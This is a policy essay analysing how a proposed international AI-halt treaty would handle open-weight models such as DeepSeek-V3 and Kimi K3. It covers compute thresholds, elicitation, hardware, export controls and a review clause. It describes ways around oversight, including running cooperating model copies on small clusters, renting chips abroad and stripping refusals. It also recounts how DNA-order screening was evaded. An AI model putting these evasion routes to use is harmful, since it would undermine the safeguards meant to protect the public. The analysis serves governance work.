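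The guidelines also cover modifiers who neither know nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. Their threshold is a third of a fixed amount, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for most models and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for those with systemic risk. If DeepSeek had kept V3's training compute secret, a modifier might have faced a threshold over thirty times lower than the one based on the actual figure. A treaty with an absolute cap would avoid this problem, because inspectors would need to measure only the new training.

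The guidelines do not specify who must keep a model's documents up to date after a modification below the threshold, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The law firm thinks they imply that the duty stays with the original provider, even if it had nothing to do with the change. DeepSeek would then have to update V3's documents to cover changes made by strangers. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) also raises the question of whether an older model could lose the extra time that the EU gives such models to comply if it is modified, which the Act does not clearly answer. A treaty should settle both points in its text.

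The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to decide when to enforce the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

### What lawful developers would lose

The MIRI draft's limits would not affect most people who fine-tune V3. A bank that trained it on a billion tokens of its own documents would reach only 1/45 of the reporting threshold, and nearly every student, hospital and small business would also stay below the threshold.

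The limits would first affect developers who need to teach a model a lot of new material. Suppose a university wants V3 to work well in a language that was scarce in the model's original training data, and has collected 100 billion tokens of text. Training on all of it once would take 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the university would have to go through the draft's full approval process. It could avoid this by using only 40 billion tokens, though the model would not work as well. Many developers would probably do the same, so the reporting threshold would in effect become a cap for those without a legal department.

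Companies like Cursor would lose the most. The draft would have made both Composer models illegal, although they are specialised for programming. Their customers would have lost a cheaper alternative to the leading closed models, and companies that had trained strong models before the treaty would have kept more of the market. But a treaty intended to halt AI development can hardly exempt programming. AI companies use programming models to build better AI, so improvements to these models are among those the drafters most want to prevent.

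Exceptions are easier to justify in other fields. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body authorise specific activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, although the United States or China could veto a decision. The book version's *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. Both texts let approved activities exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or be presumed approved between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither exception clause mentions the lower cap for post-training, an omission that one added sentence would fix. As written, a medical company that wanted to train V3 further with 2 × 10²³ FLOP could argue that the presumption covers it, while an inspector could argue that the cap forbids it.

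The choice between separate and cumulative limits also affects lawful users. V3's training data includes nothing about events after 2024, so a business that relies on it will want to update it regularly. Suppose the business trains it on 20 billion tokens of new text each year, using 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. It would never have to report anything if the limits applied to each run separately, but under a lifetime total it would pass the reporting line in the third year and the cap in the twenty-third. Scher and colleagues expect a halt could last decades, so an annual allowance would serve such users better than a lifetime one.

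## What can be done if an exempted model proves dangerous

A model that was safe to exempt when a treaty was signed could become dangerous later even if nobody trains it further, and a limit on further training would not prevent that. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 have not changed since December 2024, but people keep finding ways to get better results from models like it.

### How unchanged weights become more capable

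Elicitation means getting more capability out of a model through better prompting, tools or light training. In 2025 Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues tried to improve the open-weight model Qwen3 8B by changing only its instructions. A language model repeatedly read the record of failed attempts and rewrote the instructions. On a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the score rose from about 42% to 62%. Reinforcement learning, which changed the weights, raised it to only about 43%.

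Models also perform better when they are allowed to work for longer. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which leading models tried to break into simulated company networks. Raising the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to raise it.

Another method is to run many copies and keep the best result. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave real programming problems to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight relative of V3. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The method works well when a computer can check the answers, as it can with most programming. It would also suit hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It helps much less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

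A little further training can add abilities that nobody knew how to bring out when the model was released. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues taught an open model with 32 billion parameters to reason at length, using only 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and used at most 1/400 of the computation at which the MIRI draft would start to require reporting.

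In an online discussion of open models that spring, one participant argued that governments should judge open weights by training computation and by how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, because the abilities people can elicit from a model will change after its release, and nobody can undo the release. The participant's example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, when nobody outside the leading labs knew how to make a reasoning model. Seven months later, anyone could have turned it into one cheaply. The same could happen with more dangerous abilities. A closed model would acquire them first, the method would become known, and people would apply it to open models that had passed every test at release.

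Another participant replied that such a rule came too late for Llama 3, and preferred to ban the publication of models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. That ban would depend on tests at release, so it has the weakness that the first participant described.

Training computation indicates a model's potential better than a single test on release day, but drafters cannot compare it directly across years because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Kimi K3 probably took a little under three times as much computation as V3. With 19 months of improvement at that rate, its training would be equivalent to using about 16 times V3's computation. A treaty could use the adjusted figure to decide which models to re-test most often, and base any decision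 to end an exemption on the test results.

### Whether the premise of August 2025 still holds

The MIRI draft lets people run old models partly because the AIs that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in developing superintelligence. This premise still holds for V3 but is hard to defend for the best open models of late 2026.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models on public sale at the start of September, by Raschka's measure. Its predecessor, K3, is already meant for some of the work the treaty would restrict. Moonshot AI mentions chip design among K3's abilities, and Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts the design of better AI chips. NVIDIA describes K3 as a model for long programming tasks, and programming is a large part of AI research.

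danielms, who wants to halt frontier development, argues that current open models can't improve themselves or work alone for long enough to matter. That may be true, but the premise requires more than that. A model that made a team of human researchers twice as productive would advance the field substantially without ever working alone.

Research done with exempt models could weaken the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that if AI methods kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same assurance. The threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The draft bans the research that causes this progress, but a capable open model might let a small group do more of it in secret.

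Inspectors would also find this use harder to detect than illegal training. They can tell training from inference by the traffic between chips, but they would have to see what people ask a model to tell whether it is helping a hospital or designing a better training method. Some AI companies already screen requests for signs of weapons work, but Scher and colleagues doubt this screening is comprehensive. They warn that checking inference could become impossible if models advanced far enough before a treaty began.

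Before exempting the best open models, negotiators should test how well they do AI research, and either leave those that do well out of the exemption or accept some monitoring of how people use them.

### What it takes to run V3 and Kimi K3

The main physical obstacle to running a large model is memory. The memory needed to hold the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. The table compares this with the memory of 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB).

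| Model | Precision | Memory for weights | H100s needed to hold them | Fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 671 GB | 9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4-bit | 336 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 8-bit | 2,800 GB | 35 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 18 | No |

These figures are minimums. The published files are somewhat larger because some parts of a model need higher precision, and a running model needs extra memory for the text it is processing. K3's 4-bit files total 1,560 GB, which would take 20 H100s to hold.

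Other chips have more memory for their speed, and the draft limits only speed. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that memory matters less than speed for AI training, which is a good reason for a rule about training. But when a model runs for a single user, the amount and speed of the memory usually matter more than computing speed, because the chips have to read every weight in use from memory to write each token but do very little arithmetic with it.

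Nvidia's H20 shows how large the gap can be. Nvidia designed it for sale in China under earlier US export limits, so it does arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed, but it has 96 GB of memory, more than the H100. A company could keep 107 H20s together without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, and they would have about 10,300 GB of memory, enough for six copies of K3.

Ordinary computers can also have a lot of memory. In March 2025, a $9,499 Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory ran an update of V3. Four of these desktops, costing about $38,000, could hold K3 at 4-bit precision, and together they would have less computing power than one H100.

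A user can manage with even less by reading the weights from a solid-state drive as the model needs them. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 GB at 4-bit precision. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would take more than seven seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about two hours. That is too slow for a business, but someone with one important question might accept it.

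Running a model at scale takes far more hardware than a desktop computer. DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in February 2025, its services running V3 and R1 generated 168 billion tokens using an average of about 1,800 chips. A desktop generating 20 tokens a second would need 266 years to produce that many.

At DeepSeek's rate, sixteen chips could run more than 800 conversations with V3 at once, each at 20 tokens a second. A cluster that small would be less efficient, because DeepSeek spread the model's experts across many chips, but several hundred conversations seems realistic. An unmonitored group could therefore run a fair-sized team of V3 agents.

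Hardware limits protect against some dangers more than others. Someone who wanted a plan for a biological weapon, and help with mistakes in the laboratory, would need very little computing power. A desktop generating 20 tokens a second produces 1.7 million tokens a day, about a dozen books' worth. Automated hacking of thousands of targets and AI research by large teams of agents would take much more. Hardware limits could hold back both, but would hardly affect the person planning a biological attack.

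### Stopping a dangerous model in monitored clusters

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already be at every cluster above the limit when a model proved dangerous, so they could check whether the operators had stopped running it.

The draft doesn't clearly let them order the operators to stop, though. The head of the treaty body can make emergency changes to the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, but none of these changes would stop a company from running V3. Lowering the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to four would bring more machines under monitoring, but it would affect everyone with a small cluster, whatever they used it for. It would also be slow, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to need about two years to find all the clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s, and smaller ones are harder to find.

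The draft's restrictions on connections between chips would not help either, because they are meant to prevent training while still letting a cluster run models. A limit on how fast chips can read their memory would be more useful, because it would directly slow a model down as it generates answers. Article VII already allows such limits as a way to detect or prevent prohibited work, so the draft would still need to add a power to prohibit running a named model.

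The treaty body could use that power without shutting the model down for everyone. If V3 turned out to be dangerous only in biology, the body could let companies keep serving it from monitored clusters with a filter that blocked dangerous biology requests. Inspectors could test the filter by sending it prohibited questions. A total ban on serving would be simpler to check but would cut off many harmless users.

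Drafters should also decide whether several small clusters count as one. The draft treats chips connected at more than 25 gigabits a second as a single cluster, and training across distant sites needs fast connections. But copies of V3 that divide up a task only have to send each other text, which a home internet connection can carry. The draft also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", and a sentence confirming that this includes cooperating copies of a model would close most of the legal loophole, though such arrangements would still be difficult to detect.

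### Export controls on chips

A government that can't recall weights can still restrict the hardware that runs them. Khawam's advice to apply export controls at the right chokepoints fits the chip industry well, because a few companies control its main stages. MIRI notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three companies dominate the market for high-speed memory. Of these, high-speed memory matters most for running large models, so a treaty could track it as well as finished chips. The MIRI draft already calls for monitoring memory factories.

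The American attempt to keep advanced chips from China has had mixed results. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies lawfully buy large volumes of advanced AI chips and get around the controls by renting others through the cloud. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of using controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

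Critics conclude that the chip controls have failed. An article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the use of the top models in 2026. But the controls had many loopholes, so this is weak evidence about what complete controls would do. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they made in a single year on US hardware, so they still depended on it.

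Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that the controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. A delay is enough for a treaty, because if K3 proved dangerous, keeping large clusters away from hostile users for two years would give others time to repair software and improve their defences.

Controls would have to cover every chipmaker, since K3 does not depend on Nvidia. Lv reports that Moonshot AI also tested it on other companies' chips. Controls would also have to cover rented chips. International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that governments focus too much on denying chips and too little on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. This argument is sensible for a model as large as K3. Most people who want to run it will rent the machines, so a rule requiring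 cloud companies to verify their customers would affect more of them than a rule about shipping chips.

### States outside the treaty

A country that never joins the treaty can hold the same weights as the members, and its companies can offer them for download. But members can withhold hardware, and the MIRI draft would forbid them to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties without special permission.

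MIRI expects this to work gradually. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-party's stock would shrink until it could no longer run the best existing models at a competitive price. Meanwhile, its government could get access to the coalition's computing clusters by joining, and would need those clusters to provide K3 to millions of people if it had no chips of its own.

Chip denial is much less useful in an emergency, because it doesn't remove the chips a country already has. Suppose a non-party has 1,000 H100s when tests show that K3 is dangerous. Those chips have enough memory for about 50 copies of the model. If a tenth of them failed each year, 59% would still be working after five years. A government that cared more about having a weapon than about competitive prices could keep running K3 for a long time.

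The draft also leaves a way around denial, because non-parties could still rent chips inside member states, though inspectors would check that nobody used them for illegal training. Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rentals if necessary. If K3 lost its exemption, members would have to stop both their own companies and foreign customers from running it on their clusters. The allegation about Moonshot AI and Thailand suggests that it can be hard to know who is really using a machine.

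The draft allows sabotage or military attack only as a last resort against efforts to build or deploy superintelligence. A country outside the treaty that used K3 to plan cyberattacks would not be building or deploying superintelligence, and stretching the provision to cover ordinary misuse would itself be dangerous. Members could still impose sanctions, refuse to buy the country's AI services, and share evidence of attacks.

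Researchers in a country outside the treaty, where the members' research ban would not apply, might also develop and publish a better way to run old models. People everywhere could then apply the method to weights they already had. The treaty body would therefore need to follow research outside the coalition and re-test exempt models when an important advance appeared.

### Patching software and screening DNA orders

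Defensive measures have one large advantage over the others: they work whether or not anyone knows who has the weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, as well as flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for decades, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If so, software makers had roughly that long to fix the flaws Mythos found before open models reached a similar level, between August and November.

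A halt would make this work easier, because the attackers' models would stop improving so quickly. A browser maker could run K3 against its own code thousands of times, using the best known prompts, and fix the flaws it found. It would have to repeat this when people found better ways to elicit the model's abilities, but it wouldn't face a stronger model every few months.

Old equipment is hard to defend because many hospitals and factories run machines that their makers no longer update. Some owners also never install the updates they get. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical software, but expect attackers to be ahead for a time. They also think defence may be impractical against some threats, such as biological weapons.

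For biological weapons, the most practical checkpoint is the purchase of DNA. Few people can make long strands themselves, so most order them from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening can stop a person who has a workable plan, even one that an exempted model wrote on a private computer.

Current screening has serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 of which sent them. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They then worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

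An AI treaty could require its members to make the screening of DNA orders compulsory. This would cost far less than searching for weights, and it would protect against every model, including ones that nobody has tested. It would not stop a state with its own laboratories. It would also not stop someone who bought a machine that makes DNA, unless the machine's maker built in the same check.

### A review clause

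The MIRI draft has two review procedures, and neither suits old models. The testing power in Article XIII does not cover unaltered models such as V3, although, according to the notes, new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better. Article XIV provides for a conference every three years, which the drafters say may be too long. V3 and K3.1 Pro were released less than two years apart.

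*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the opposite problem of how to decide that a treaty's limits can safely be relaxed. The arms and environmental treaties it surveys set no specific conditions for ending. Finke warns that governments may reject a council of experts asked a very broad question, such as whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, because the experts might weigh the risks differently. Narrower questions, agreed in advance, would leave less to dispute. But a precise test can miss part of the risk, and interested companies would try to influence any test.

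The same reasoning applies to ending an exemption. A workable clause might contain these rules:

1. The treaty body re-tests the strongest exempt models every six months and the others every two years. It also tests at once after a serious incident, or after someone publishes a much better way to run existing models.
2. Two teams, one chosen by the United States and one by China, work separately. Any other member may repeat the tests on its own copy.
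3. Before testing, the teams remove the model's refusals. They use the best known prompts and tools, allow many attempts, and add as much further training as anyone may do without reporting it.
4. The exemption ends if the model crosses a fixed line in biology, hacking or AI research.
5. If both teams find that the model has crossed a line, the exemption is suspended automatically. If only one does, the suspension lasts 90 days while a third team from other member states decides.
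6. The Executive Council can restore an exemption only by consensus.

Without the third rule, testers would examine a safer model than the one criminals have. The last two rules prevent either leading country from using a veto to protect its own companies' models.

The lines need to be concrete. In biology, the teams could run a controlled trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as weapons work. The model would fail if its users did substantially better than beginners with only a search engine. In hacking, it would fail if it broke into a well-defended test network without human help. In AI research, it would fail if it substantially shortened the time that skilled researchers took to improve a small model. Negotiators should set each line somewhat below the level they consider intolerable, because people will probably find ways to make the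 model more capable after the test.

If V3 failed its test, stronger models would probably be dangerous too. The clause should therefore suspend every exempt model that is at least as capable in the same field, unless that model passes its own test. Copies that have not been retrained, including compressed ones, should lose the exemption when the original does.

If V3 fails a test, the treaty body should first warn hosting platforms, cloud companies and the relevant defenders in confidence, because a public announcement that anyone can use V3 to make a weapon would send people to download it. Security researchers similarly warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. Within a few days, platforms would close the download pages, and operators of monitored clusters would stop running the model or add a filter. The treaty body would publish the result only after these steps, without the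 details that would help an attacker. If the problem was hacking, software makers might need a few more weeks of secrecy to release patches.

Harmless users would need time to replace the model. A hospital that used V3 to summarise notes could have six months to switch, provided it kept the model on its own network and reported this. A company that sold open access to the public should get no delay. Punishing private holders would achieve little at this stage, since most would not hear of the decision in time.

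A government that had built public services on a suspended model might prefer to leave the treaty. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, because a rival could build a large datacentre in about that time. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, which would keep the country bound during the most dangerous months after a failed test. Members could also make leaving less tempting by offering the country access to a permitted model of similar quality.
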